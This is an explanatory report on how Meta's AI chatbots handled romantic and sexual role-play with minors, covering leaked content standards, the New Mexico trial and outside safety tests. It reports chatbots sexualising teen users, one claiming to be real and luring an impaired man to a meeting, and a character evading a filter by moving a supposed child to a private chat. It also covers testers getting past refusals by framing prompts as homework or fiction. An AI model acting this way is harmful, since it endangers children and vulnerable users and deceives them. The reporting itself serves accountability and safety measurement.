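The argument is a reasonable one for building companions, since Meta had been slow to respond to TikTok and people will stop using a chatbot that bores them. It is a weaker reason to permit romance, and weaker still to permit it for minors, because a character can remember a user's hobbies and send the first message without flirting. But people used the characters mainly for companionship, often romantic, so strict limits on romance would have affected the most popular use of a product that Zuckerberg was impatient to grow.

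Meta also had commercial reasons to be careful. Its early limits had protected a business that depended on advertisers, and Clegg's email was partly about Meta's reputation. Executives could disagree about romantic chatbots while all trying to do what was best for the company.

The free-expression argument appears in the February 2024 summary only as a phrase about choice and non-censorship. For adults, the full argument would be that people already read and write erotic fiction, and role-play with a chatbot is private and involves no other person, so a company that forbids it is imposing its own taste. At the 2026 trial, Meta's executives applied a similar principle to its social media apps, stressing that the company kept improving safety without infringing free speech or censoring users, as AM 920 The Answer's *Landmark trial in New Mexico to decide whether Meta misled users* reports.

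The free-expression argument does not explain the decision about parental controls. Letting parents turn off a chatbot for their own child gives families a new choice without restricting other adults. A company might object that this could restrict what a teenager can read or say, but nobody quoted in the filing attributes that objection to Zuckerberg. Free expression also may not have been his motive for the looser rules. The summary records how he thought Meta should frame its "narrative", which may have been his reason for the policy or his advice on how to present it.

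### Two readings of Zuckerberg's role

New Mexico argued in its filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff, who handle abuse and safety, and declined to impose reasonable limits. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even those documents clearly show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 chatbots for romantic purposes.

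Stone also disputed the Reuters headline that Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors. "The documents you cite in the story itself contradict this headline," he wrote in an X post that Benzinga quoted.

Much of what the two sides assert can be true at once. Zuckerberg could have wanted to keep explicit conversation from younger teenagers and still refused to let their parents turn the chatbots off. He could also have opposed romance between adults and underage characters while wanting looser rules for adults in general. Stone is right that the February message contradicts any suggestion that Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots for young children. The March messages support the separate claim that he blocked other limits, which is consistent with the February message.

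The two sides disagree more about parental controls. The state relies on the employee's message that Zuckerberg made the decision to refuse them. Stone's reply, as quoted by Reuters, calls the overall picture inaccurate but cites only Zuckerberg's directions on explicit content and underage characters. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* includes a further statement from Meta, which said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram and that it had announced more controls in October 2025. Being able to see that a chat took place does not let parents prevent it, and the 2025 announcement does not show who refused the controls in 2024.

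The Journal's sources described a veto by Zuckerberg followed by a long campaign to change his mind, while Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. The meeting summary and the March messages make the sources' account more believable, because employees wrote them at the time and both support it. They are not fully independent confirmation, because the Journal's unnamed sources may include people who wrote or read those messages.

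On Meta's reading, Zuckerberg directed in February 2024 that adults should not have romantic conversations with underage characters. If so, Meta did not carry out the direction. In April 2025 it still allowed adults to have romantic role-play with characters that described themselves as high-school age, and one sexualised schoolgirl character had passed its review. Staff were still lobbying against such characters in late 2024, which they would not have needed to do if Zuckerberg had settled the matter in their favour months before.

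The colleague may have misreported what Zuckerberg said, Zuckerberg may have changed his mind, or the product group may have ignored his direction or read it narrowly. Stone's wording allows for a narrow reading because he referred to adults who "create" such chatbots, while the message concerned adults who interact with them. A rule against creating a romantic companion labelled as a minor might not cover a schoolgirl character whose maker never mentioned romance. How blame divides between Zuckerberg and his managers depends on which explanation is right, but in every case Meta released a product that its head of child safety policy had called indefensible.

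The complaint about cherry-picking has some merit, since a party to a lawsuit quotes what helps its case and the public has seen fragments of longer conversations. A fuller record could include the proposal that Zuckerberg found too restrictive, or a message in which he explained his objection to parental controls. Meta has the records and is well placed to supply that context.

The absence of messages from Zuckerberg in the filing does not show that he was uninvolved. Chief executives often make decisions in meetings and leave others to write them down, and the 20 February summary records one such meeting. Without those messages, the public does not have his exact words or his reasons.

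### What the trial added

The trial let the state question some of the people involved. On 4 March 2026, jurors watched a deposition in which Zuckerberg rejected claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive (Lee 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). Davis testified in person on 16 March. Hughes (2026), in *Meta's Antigone Davis draws on personal experience in New Mexico trial testimony*, says she gave a personal view of how the company was working to help its users. It is not clear whether lawyers asked her about her reply to Sinha.

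The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms, and did not need to settle who had made the chatbot decisions. The evidence in that phase was mainly about the platforms and what Meta had told the public about them.

Chatbots came up again in May, when a judge heard the second phase without a jury. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified on 7 May about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions and the dangers to users under 18. In its August order, the First Judicial District Court relied on that testimony for a single finding, that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to sexualised use of the chatbots. The judge made no finding of fact about the exemption for romantic role-play, the refusal of parental controls or Zuckerberg's part in either.

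## What Meta's written rules allowed

Jeff Horwitz obtained a copy of the rules that Meta gave the people training its chatbots. Reuters published his report on 14 August 2025, and Global News in Canada ran it as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was genuine. It covered both Meta AI and AI characters, and it listed approvals from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist.

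The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted that permission in August 2025, after Reuters asked about it.

### What the standards permitted with children

The document explained its rules largely through examples. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* (Bellan, 2025) describes sample prompts with acceptable answers, unacceptable answers and the reasoning behind them. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, one section dealt with users who describe themselves as children. So Meta's written rules considered the age a user stated, not only the age on the account.

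These rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child, declare its love and take part in romantic role-play. It could also praise a child's looks, and one approved answer did so for a user who said they were eight. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reported the same day that the approved samples of role-play with a minor included physical intimacy that stopped short of a sexual act.

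The standards set two main limits. The first barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. "Child" seems to have meant anyone under 18, since the samples included a high-school student as well as the eight-year-old. The second barred chatbots from describing children in terms that made them sound sexually desirable, but it applied only to children under 13.

None of the published extracts contains that second ban for teenagers aged 13 to 17. Read literally, they allowed a chatbot to describe a 14-year-old as desirable as long as it did not describe a sexual act. Reuters published only extracts, so the rest of the document may have prohibited this.

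Meta's minimum age for using the chatbots is also 13. Markey (2025) complained that Meta claimed to keep children off its platforms while its standards repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to them. It is reasonable to write rules for users under 13, since some will use the chatbots anyway, but a company might be expected to tell its chatbot to end the conversation when a user says they are eight. Markey asked Meta whether its chatbots would stop or flag such a conversation.

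Other parts of the standards also banned something but allowed content close to it. Meta AI could not use hate speech, but it could write statements demeaning people for their race. It could create a picture of an elderly person being beaten if the picture did not show death or gore. It could make up a damaging medical claim about a living member of the British royal family if it added that the claim was untrue.

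### How the document shapes a chatbot

Horwitz told Tech Policy Press that the standards called an answer "acceptable" if Meta would not adjust the model to prevent it, even if the answer was a little unfortunate. The standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for a love story in the style of *Romeo and Juliet*, and the model produces two drafts. One is an innocent story about two fictional teenagers. In the other, the chatbot plays Romeo and speaks to the user as Juliet. A contract worker has to judge both drafts against the standards.

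The first draft passes under guidelines that Meta's contractors were using by September 2025, because it is non-sexual fiction and neither the user nor the chatbot is a character in it. The second draft fails. Engineers use many such judgements to train the model, which becomes more likely to tell a story than to role-play as a lover. Testers can then send similar requests to the finished chatbot and count every answer like the second draft as a violation.

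Under the older standards, the worker could have passed both drafts. Training would then not have discouraged the second on safety grounds. If the user had asked to be Juliet, the second draft might have scored higher on Meta's separate measure of helpfulness, because playing the part does more of what the user asked. Testers working from the same document would also have recorded no violation, so a mistake in the rules could have gone unnoticed in both training and testing.

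Horwitz called these rules "an operational document" that Meta was using to train the model. The public doesn't know exactly how Meta turned judgements under the rules into training data, or whether its red teams used them.

Contract workers do much of this kind of work. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes workers hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier who review people's conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve the chatbots. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation that found hundreds of Meta contractors posing as teenagers to see how other companies' chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex.

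A Chinese summary of the same investigation, 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), says one round completed in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts. At least 239 of the 3,748 prompts in one spreadsheet concerned sex or relationships. Meta called such testing responsible and standard in the industry, and said it did not train its own models on the results. The project shows that Meta could organise large-scale tests with supposed minors, but not how often it tested its own chatbots this way or which rules it used to judge them.

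### Which of the Journal's findings broke the rules

The Journal ran its tests in early 2025, and Reuters reported on the standards that August. Meta has not said how long the standards had included the disputed passages, so applying them to the Journal's findings assumes they were in force during the tests. That is likely, given the exemption for romantic role-play that the Journal described.

Meta's standards banned descriptions of sexual acts in role-play with a child, but training and filters failed to enforce the ban. Meta AI engaged in graphic role-play with users whose accounts or statements identified them as 13 or 14.

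The romantic conversation before those scenes was probably within the rules. A chatbot could tell a 14-year-old that it loved her and begin a romantic scenario, and a contract worker following the standards would have had no reason to object. The chatbot speaking in John Cena's voice may have broken the rules only when the scene became explicit.

This permission also made the ban harder to enforce. A language model continues the story it is given, and a romantic scene often leads to sex. A chatbot that refuses all romance with minors can stop at the first suggestion of it, but one that allows romance has to detect when "sensual" becomes sexual, perhaps after many replies that its training treated as acceptable. The Journal found that Meta AI sometimes refused a scenario and then allowed it later in the conversation. Allowing romance may therefore have contributed even to replies that broke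 the rules.

The scene in which Meta AI played a track coach in a relationship with a middle-school student is harder to classify. TechSpot called it romantic, and the standards may have allowed it if it did not become sexual. If the student was under 13, the extra limit for that age group could have applied, but it barred describing the child as desirable and did not forbid the relationship itself.

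Meta's first correction may have followed the same line. If TechSpot is right that the new version for teen accounts still allowed kissing, Meta was allowing some romance with teenagers a few months before it called the written permission an error.

The published passages about children mainly concern children as users, so they don't show what an adult was allowed to do with a character presented as a minor. They also don't show whether the sexualised eighth-grade character passed review because a reviewer made a mistake or because the rules allowed it.

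The Journal found that one character suggested meeting the user at a real café. Horwitz found no restriction in the document on chatbots proposing real-life meetings or claiming to be real people.

His second report described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke and recent bouts of confusion. He had exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a later version of the character Meta had made with Kendall Jenner. The chatbot assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. The standards, as Horwitz described them, did not prohibit the chatbot from claiming to be real or from inviting him to meet.

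### Meta's explanation

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the examples and notes about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He told Reuters that those policies banned content that sexualises children and "sexualized role play between adults and minors". He told The Verge, according to techyes' *Meta ai rules chatbots romantic minors*, that the policies were separate from hundreds of examples, notes and annotations by teams working through hypothetical cases. He did not say who had written the disputed notes or how long they had been in the document.

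This could be true, because senior staff who approve a 200-page document may read its main rules and skip many of the examples, and someone could have added notes after they approved it. Stone told Bellan that incorrect notes "were added to the underlying document". Earlier drafts would show when the notes were added, and Hawley (2025), a US senator, asked Meta for every version.

But the disputed text looks more deliberate than a stray note. It generally allowed romantic conversation with children, banned describing sexual acts, and set a stricter limit for children under 13. The exceptions for demeaning statements and violent pictures follow a similar pattern. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised.

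The approvals also count against Meta's explanation, though they don't prove that each approver had read the passages. Either the lawyers, policy staff and chief ethicist read and accepted them, or Meta's approval process let rules about children reach its trainers without adequate review. The distinction between policies and examples would have meant little to a contract worker deciding whether to pass an answer, because the examples were the part of the document that most closely resembled that decision.

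Belanger (2025), in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, points out that users could not tell how Meta defined "sexualized role play". The drafters may have considered "sensual" conversation less than sexualised, and so thought the passages consistent with the policy Stone quoted.

Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. That helps explain the explicit scenes, which both the policies and the standards prohibited, but it is a weaker explanation for the romantic ones, because a worker who followed the written standards exactly would have approved them.

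*Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes two experts who explained the rules differently. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought Meta's rush to release chatbots had encouraged lax guidelines. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project argued that staff had given in after Zuckerberg scolded them for being cautious. Hanna's explanation would fit Meta's claim of error better than Jain's, but both experts were interpreting Reuters' reporting, and neither offered new evidence about who wrote the passages.

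Meta's later statements also make it less convincing that the deleted passages were simply a drafting error. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway conceded that earlier guidelines had been inadequate. She was announcing changes on self-harm, suicide and eating disorders as well as romance, so her remark was not specifically about the deleted passages. Still, Meta had until then let chatbots discuss these subjects with teenagers when it considered the conversation appropriate. Together with the earlier exemption and the 2024 messages about romantic chatbots for users under 18, this suggests that some romance with minors was an accepted part of the product, whatever Meta's most senior executives had intended.

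### Hosting content and producing it

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, discussed the standards with Horwitz. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces it. She said the law had no answers yet, but that producing the content was "clearly a different question" morally, ethically and technically.

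Meta trained the model that writes its chatbots' replies, approved the standards used in that training and sends the replies to users. It therefore can't explain a flirtatious message to a child as something its moderators missed, as it might if another user had written it.

In some cases, Meta's standards were stricter for the chatbot than for users. Meta AI had to refuse certain sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, although Horwitz thought that a user could probably post a similar picture. The standards suggested that the chatbot could deflect such a request by showing her holding an enormous fish instead. On romantic conversation with children, the rules were looser for the chatbot. Horwitz was confident that Meta would not allow a person on its platforms to talk to a child in the way the standards allowed a chatbot to.

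The arguments for treating a chatbot more leniently than a person are much weaker for children than for adults. One is that a chatbot has no plan to meet and abuse the child, as a person who flirts with a child might, and that the conversation may be private fiction. Some civil society groups also argue that chatbot replies express the choices of the people who make and use them, and that users have a right to receive information. But a child receives the message whether or not a person wrote it, and a company can withhold romantic role-play from minors without taking it away from adults.

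### The rules that replaced the passages

Meta would not give Reuters its revised standards. Sarah Gardner, head of the campaign group Heat Initiative, told Bellan that she would not take Meta's word for the change and called on the company to publish the standards. Part of the new text became public in September 2025, when Business Insider obtained guidelines that contractors were using to train the chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* says Business Insider published an excerpt showing what content was acceptable and unacceptable.

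The revised guidelines banned romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. The ban on playing a minor explicitly covered adults talking to characters presented as schoolchildren, a case the published passages of the old document had left unclear. The guidelines also banned flirting with minors and advising them about potentially romantic physical contact, including holding hands and hugging.

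The guidelines still allowed a chatbot to discuss the sexual exploitation of children in an academic or clinical context, but not to describe it in a sexualised way or encourage it. Creative Collaboration's *Meta has new safety guardrails for kids talking to its AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the guidelines defined "discuss" as "providing information without visualization". This distinction is useful because an abused child may need to ask what happened to them, and a chatbot that refused the whole subject could not answer. The exception for stories like *Romeo and Juliet* similarly allowed ordinary schoolwork.

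The new rule was simpler to apply than the old one because it banned any romance between the chatbot and a teenager. Contract workers no longer had to decide how sensual a reply to a teenager could be. It is less clear whether the rules stopped treating children under 13 separately. Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* still lists a separate ban on sexualising children under 13, but Creative Collaboration describes a ban on sexualised descriptions of any minor. The separate ban may have been left over from the older text or may have carried some stricter requirement.

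Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy against "sexualized or romantic" role-play involving minors, according to Fox News. His August statement to Reuters about the existing policies had mentioned only sexualised role-play. Adding "romantic" ruled out role-play that the old standards had allowed, and it casts some doubt on the claim that the existing policies had been clear all along.

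Meta did not change the rules that let chatbots engage in romantic role-play with adults, so the new ban works only when the chatbot treats the user as a minor.

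## What later tests of chatbots with teenage accounts found

By August 2025 Meta AI had become much better at blocking sexual content on teen accounts, but testers could still sometimes get explicit role-play from it. Chatbots from other companies failed similar tests, most clearly Character.AI's. An expert witness at the New Mexico trial described a failure rate of up to 67%, but that figure comes from Meta's own tests of an unreleased product and doesn't measure how often teenagers' conversations went wrong.

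### Meta AI and AI characters on teen accounts

ParentsTogether Action's *Parent Advisory* (2025), published two days after the Journal's investigation, describes a conversation between Meta AI and a researcher posing as a 14-year-old. She gave her age and asked what to wear on a date with someone she had met online, and Meta AI approved of the plan. When she asked it to act out the date, it played a 24-year-old, offered her wine and started a kissing scene. It also encouraged her to deceive her parents and dismissed her worry about the age difference.

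The advisory does not give the age on the account, so the researcher may have used a teen account or an adult account on which she said she was 14. It also doesn't report how many other conversations the group tried. The group called the chatbot's behaviour grooming, but Meta's content standards, which then permitted romantic role-play with children, probably allowed much of it, so Meta could have passed the same transcript in its own test.

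Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, released a much broader assessment of Meta AI on 28 August. Its testers used accounts that listed teenage ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. They brought up self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, hate speech and sex, and judged whether the replies were safe for a teenager, regardless of what Meta's rules allowed.

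Common Sense Media's full assessment found Meta AI "much better at identifying and filtering" sexual content for teen accounts than before Meta's fixes, but it did not always block explicit role-play. It also missed danger when the user avoided explicit words. In one conversation, a tester on a 14-year-old's account described sexual contact with a teacher who had then raised her grade. Meta AI kept asking questions about the teacher and never suggested that she tell a trusted adult.

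That failure differs from the ones the Journal reported, because the chatbot was not playing a role. A filter that looks for sexual words may miss such a conversation, and a real child describing abuse may well not use those words. Common Sense Media recommended that Meta replace keyword filters with ones that account for context.

The testers also reached AI characters from teen accounts, which the Journal had published little about. Some characters, including Meta's own "Older bro Zach", sent sexualised pictures of themselves. Role-play about taking drugs sometimes turned sexual, and in some cases the character had suggested the drugs. The assessment lists user-made characters among those that teenagers could talk to, which seems inconsistent with the rule about such characters that Meta had reportedly adopted in late 2024. The assessment may have been describing the product in general,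 though, and the rule would not have covered Zach because Meta made that character.

The assessment gives no failure rate for sexual content. Its best-known figure is about self-harm. Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media's head of AI programs, told a Senate subcommittee that only about one in five conversations that clearly raised suicide or self-harm led to an appropriate crisis response (Torney, 2025, *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*). The Washington Post reviewed the tests and, according to Torney, independently corroborated many of the results.

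Torney told the senators that the problem of sexual role-play "has not been fixed". This was harsher than the assessment, which said the problem had not been "entirely fixed" and described a large improvement. The assessment is the better guide to the trend. Torney added that his colleagues had still obtained harmful replies on 12 September, two weeks after Meta announced changes to its chatbots for teenagers. His example concerned an eating disorder, so it is not evidence that the explicit role-play had continued.

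### Characters based on real children

Reuters spent several weeks in the summer of 2025 testing chatbots that imitated celebrities. *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* describes dozens of them on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The chatbots often insisted they were the real performers, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the test user to meet. The test user was apparently an adult, so these conversations do not show how the chatbots would have responded to a teen account.

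Some of the characters represented child celebrities. When the reporter asked one, based on a 16-year-old film actor, for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image and added an admiring comment. The Journal had found adults talking to invented schoolchildren, but this image depicted a real boy. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company's tools should not have created any pictures of child celebrities.

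The finding also casts doubt on one of Meta's first fixes. In April 2025 Stone said that Meta no longer allowed people to create AI characters under 18, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025). The actor's character was available to the public about four months later, so Meta had either failed to find and remove a character made before the rule or failed to stop someone from making one after it.

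A Meta product leader had made at least three of the celebrity chatbots. Users had interacted more than 10 million times with her characters, which also included invented ones with sexual themes. Stone said she had made them for product testing, and Meta removed them soon after Reuters began trying them. Even as test products, they had reached a large audience, but the total does not show how many users were minors or how many conversations turned sexual.

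### Meta's tests of an unreleased product

Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified as an expert witness about the results of Meta's own tests at the New Mexico trial in February 2026. According to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, the tests showed that the chatbots violated Meta's content policies "up to 67% of the time". Other reports of his testimony gave the figure of about two thirds for child sexual exploitation. "Up to" means that 67% was the highest of several rates, not an average for everything Meta tested.

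Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that Meta had not released the tested product, although the university's headline suggests that the tests measured how well Meta protected children who were using its chatbots. Because teenagers did not have the product, the rate can't show how often they received such replies.

The distinction helps Meta. Companies red-team a product before launch to find its faults before customers are exposed to them, and a company that published no bad results might have tested less thoroughly. A high failure rate would be more damaging if Meta had released the product without fixing the faults.

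The result still shows how difficult the task was for Meta. In 2025, well after staff had warned about sexual role-play with minors, a product in development broke the company's rules on exploitation in most of the test attempts. Those rules may also have been lenient. If the testers used the content standards from before August 2025, they would have counted romantic replies to children as acceptable, and the failure rate would have been higher under the later ban on romance.

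The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what Meta counted. Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden reply to one attempt in five, and each attempt is independent. Testers who make one attempt per conversation will record a 20% failure rate, while testers of the same chatbot who make five attempts, and count the conversation as a failure if any of them succeeds, will record 67%.

### Whether Meta was unusual

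Character.AI is the closest comparison for Meta's AI characters, because its users also make chatbots with personalities and talk to them for company. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative found grooming and sexual exploitation on Character.AI, and Disney cited their findings in its letter of September 2025. Digital Citizens Alliance's *New Technologies, Same Results* describes similar cases from chatbot tests. In one, a character posing as a 34-year-old teacher expressed romantic feelings for a user posing as a 12-year-old. In another, a 21-year-old male character pressed a user, also posing as a 12-year-old, towards sex.

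A further conversation became public through Character.AI's bankruptcy in autumn 2026. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a filing in the case quotes a character, who said he was 21, in a sexual exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. After a filter blocked one of his messages, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, although the conversation was already private. The role-play continued. Meta AI showed a similar weakness in the Journal's tests when it refused a scenario but allowed it later in the conversation.

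These cases show that other companies' characters behaved this way too. They don't show which company's characters did so more often, because the testers used different prompts and judged the replies differently.

General assistants are a better comparison for Meta AI. Common Sense Media has rated several of them on a scale of risk to young people that runs from "minimal" to "unacceptable". It rated Meta AI "unacceptable" in August 2025. A week later, it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high", the next level down (*Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*, 2025). That November, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions and respond properly to them (*Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support*, 2025).

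Common Sense Media's October 2026 report on ChatGPT for Teens found that the product refused explicit sexual role-play, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The group still rated it an "unacceptable risk", partly because alerts to parents and support for teenagers in crisis did not work as intended. Two products can get the same overall rating for different reasons, so the ratings can't be used to rank companies on sexual content.

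ChatGPT for Teens did better on explicit role-play than Meta AI had, but the tests were more than a year apart. Meta tightened its written rules in that time, and Meta AI may have improved too. Still, the comparison shows that a general assistant can refuse such scenes and remain usable, so Meta AI's explicit replies to teenagers were avoidable.

Common Sense Media has interests of its own. It ran a petition against Meta's companions while publishing its findings about them, and it receives money from technology companies, including OpenAI, whose products it evaluates. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says funders have no control over the group's published results. The group's harsh rating of an OpenAI product supports that claim, but funders could still subtly influence what it chooses to test.

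The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and advocacy group, and CNN tested ten chatbots under the same conditions and published the results on 11 March 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they created two accounts for 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses. A chatbot failed a test if it helped the supposed teenager plan a violent attack, for example with maps of schools or advice on weapons. Eight of the ten failed more than half of their tests, and Meta AI and Perplexity failed nearly all of them. Claude performed best, according to slides on the study from Better Internet for Kids (2026).

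Meta AI was among the worst performers in a 2026 test of how ten chatbots handled violence. The test did not cover sexual role-play, so it can't show whether Meta's ban on romance with minors was working by then. A chatbot's safeguards can work well on one subject and poorly on another, because a company trains the chatbot and builds filters for each subject separately.

In June 2026, WIRED revealed that Meta's contractors had posed as teenagers and sent tens of thousands of prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* adds that a company called Covalen ran the project, and that the contractors gave each account a birth date that made its user under 18 and were still active in April 2026. According to an internal Covalen document, the project produced "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance".

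If Meta sent the same prompts to its own chatbots, it has a far larger comparison than any outside group has published. But the reports give no failure rates for any company, and the documents WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the data, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. Google said its own checks showed that Gemini's responses followed its policies.

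Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts. She did not accept that a large, months-long project using accounts disguised as children was standard industry practice, according to *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026). None of the three rivals had authorised the project, and their terms of service prohibit this kind of testing. OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety tests in general, which appears to include tests by campaign groups as well as competitors. If companies strictly enforced such terms, the public would have to rely on the companies' own reports of how their chatbots treat children.

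Torney argued that Meta was worse than its rivals because it had put companions inside apps that millions of teenagers already used, and because nobody could turn Meta AI off. The first point holds even if Meta's chatbot fails less often than its rivals do, since a chatbot that fails half as often but has ten times as many teenage users will still produce more bad conversations. Meta also permitted romance with children in writing, which sets it apart from a company whose chatbot broke a rule against it. However, rivals' internal standards have not leaked in the same way, and they might also permit things the public would not expect.

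### What a failure rate measures

A test of ChatGPT from October 2026 shows how much a failure rate depends on the tester. According to Brinsa, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, by then renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, each linked to a parent's account. Researchers used each account to ask the same 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation for each question. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful.

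The researchers then returned to the 71 safe answers and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. Another 49 conversations produced a harmful answer. This persistence doubled the failure rate to 82% with the same chatbot, accounts and questions. OpenAI objected that testers do not apply the method consistently across AI products.

Neither figure is the rate for an ordinary 13-year-old, as Brinsa points out, because the researchers asked only about dangerous subjects. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often teenagers write anything similar:

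overall rate = (share of hard prompts × failure rate on hard prompts) + (share of other prompts × failure rate on other prompts)

Meta's two figures show how much this matters. Stone estimated in April 2025 that less than 0.02% of responses to users under 18 contained sexual content, while the unreleased product failed up to 67% of the time in tests. A product that failed on 67% of hard prompts and on no others would produce sexual content in about 0.02% of its responses if three in every 10,000 prompts were hard, and in about 2% if three in every 100 were. Meta's figures therefore do not contradict each other, but this example does not show that either is correct, because they concern different products and may use different definitions of failure.

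Tests exaggerate the danger by concentrating on hard prompts, but they can also miss problems that take longer to develop. The ChatGPT researchers began each question in a new conversation, while a teenager may talk to the same companion for months. Torney told the Senate that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, because the safety instructions get lost in its history. Common Sense Media also found that Meta AI remembered a tester's extreme weight-loss goals and brought them up again in later chats, which testers using a fresh account would not see.

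New accounts can distort results in other ways. OpenAI said that Common Sense Media may have done most of its testing of ChatGPT for Teens before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the results are relevant to a family's first hours with the product but may not represent later use.

The overall rate helps show how many children a failure may reach, but the rate on hard prompts is the right measure of how well a safeguard works for a child who needs it. A teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is already in the situation that Common Sense Media tested, and it doesn't help her that most users are asking about homework. The group's current minimum for recognising clear disclosures of a crisis is 95%, far above the one in five that it found at Meta. The same reasoning applies to a 14-year-old who tries to start a sexual role-play.

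Test rates can also show whether a fix helped with particular prompts, if the same testers send those prompts to Meta AI before and after the fix, from the same type of account and with the same number of attempts. Common Sense Media's finding that Meta AI had become "much better" at filtering sexual content would be more informative with two such rates. Testers would also need prompts that the company had never seen, because a company can train a chatbot to pass a published set.

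### How to measure ordinary use

To measure how often real teenagers receive sexual replies, researchers would need a random sample of their conversations, and Meta holds the records. The sample should be of users, with all of each user's conversations over a month, to show how many teenagers are affected and how long the role-plays last. It should also include adult-registered accounts whose users say they are minors or appear to be. Reviewers would apply a published definition that separates sex education from romance and explicit role-play, and report results for Meta AI and AI characters separately.

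Estimating how often chatbots give sexual responses requires a large sample if such responses are rare. If two responses in 10,000 are sexual, a reviewer who reads 10,000 will find only about two, which is too few for a reliable estimate. A reviewer who reads 500,000 would find about 100, giving a margin of error of roughly 20% of the estimate. The margin would be wider if many of those 100 came from the same few conversations.

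Reviewers can reduce their work by first sorting the conversations with a classifier, as long as they also check a sample of those it did not flag. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm that 600 of them are sexual. They then read a random 10,000 of the remaining 999,000 and find three more. That implies about 300 among all the unflagged conversations, for a total of 900. A company that counted only the sexual conversations its classifier flagged would report 600 and miss a third of the total, including conversations like the one about the teacher, which contained few of the words that trigger filters.

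Such a study would require reading teenagers' private conversations, some of them about abuse or illness. Meta already pays contract workers to read users' chats with its AI, so the intrusion would not be new, but it is a reason to remove names and limit who sees the text. An outside auditor could draw the sample and check the labels without publishing any conversations. Researchers could also recruit families willing to share their teenagers' chats. That would not require Meta's cooperation, but teenagers who have sexual conversations with a chatbot are probably among the least likely to volunteer them.

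## How minors use such chatbots and what harm is known

Many American teenagers have used chatbots for company, and in 2025 about one in twelve said they used them for romance or flirting. The main surveys don't show how many did so with Meta's chatbots. The main public evidence also doesn't show that sexual role-play with them harmed any identified child. Young people who use AI as a friend tend to be lonelier, but surveys don't show whether the chatbots cause their loneliness.

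### How many minors use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different questions. The highest comes from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that 72% of them had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The questionnaire described AI companions as "digital friends or characters" for personal conversations, and it counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them that way.

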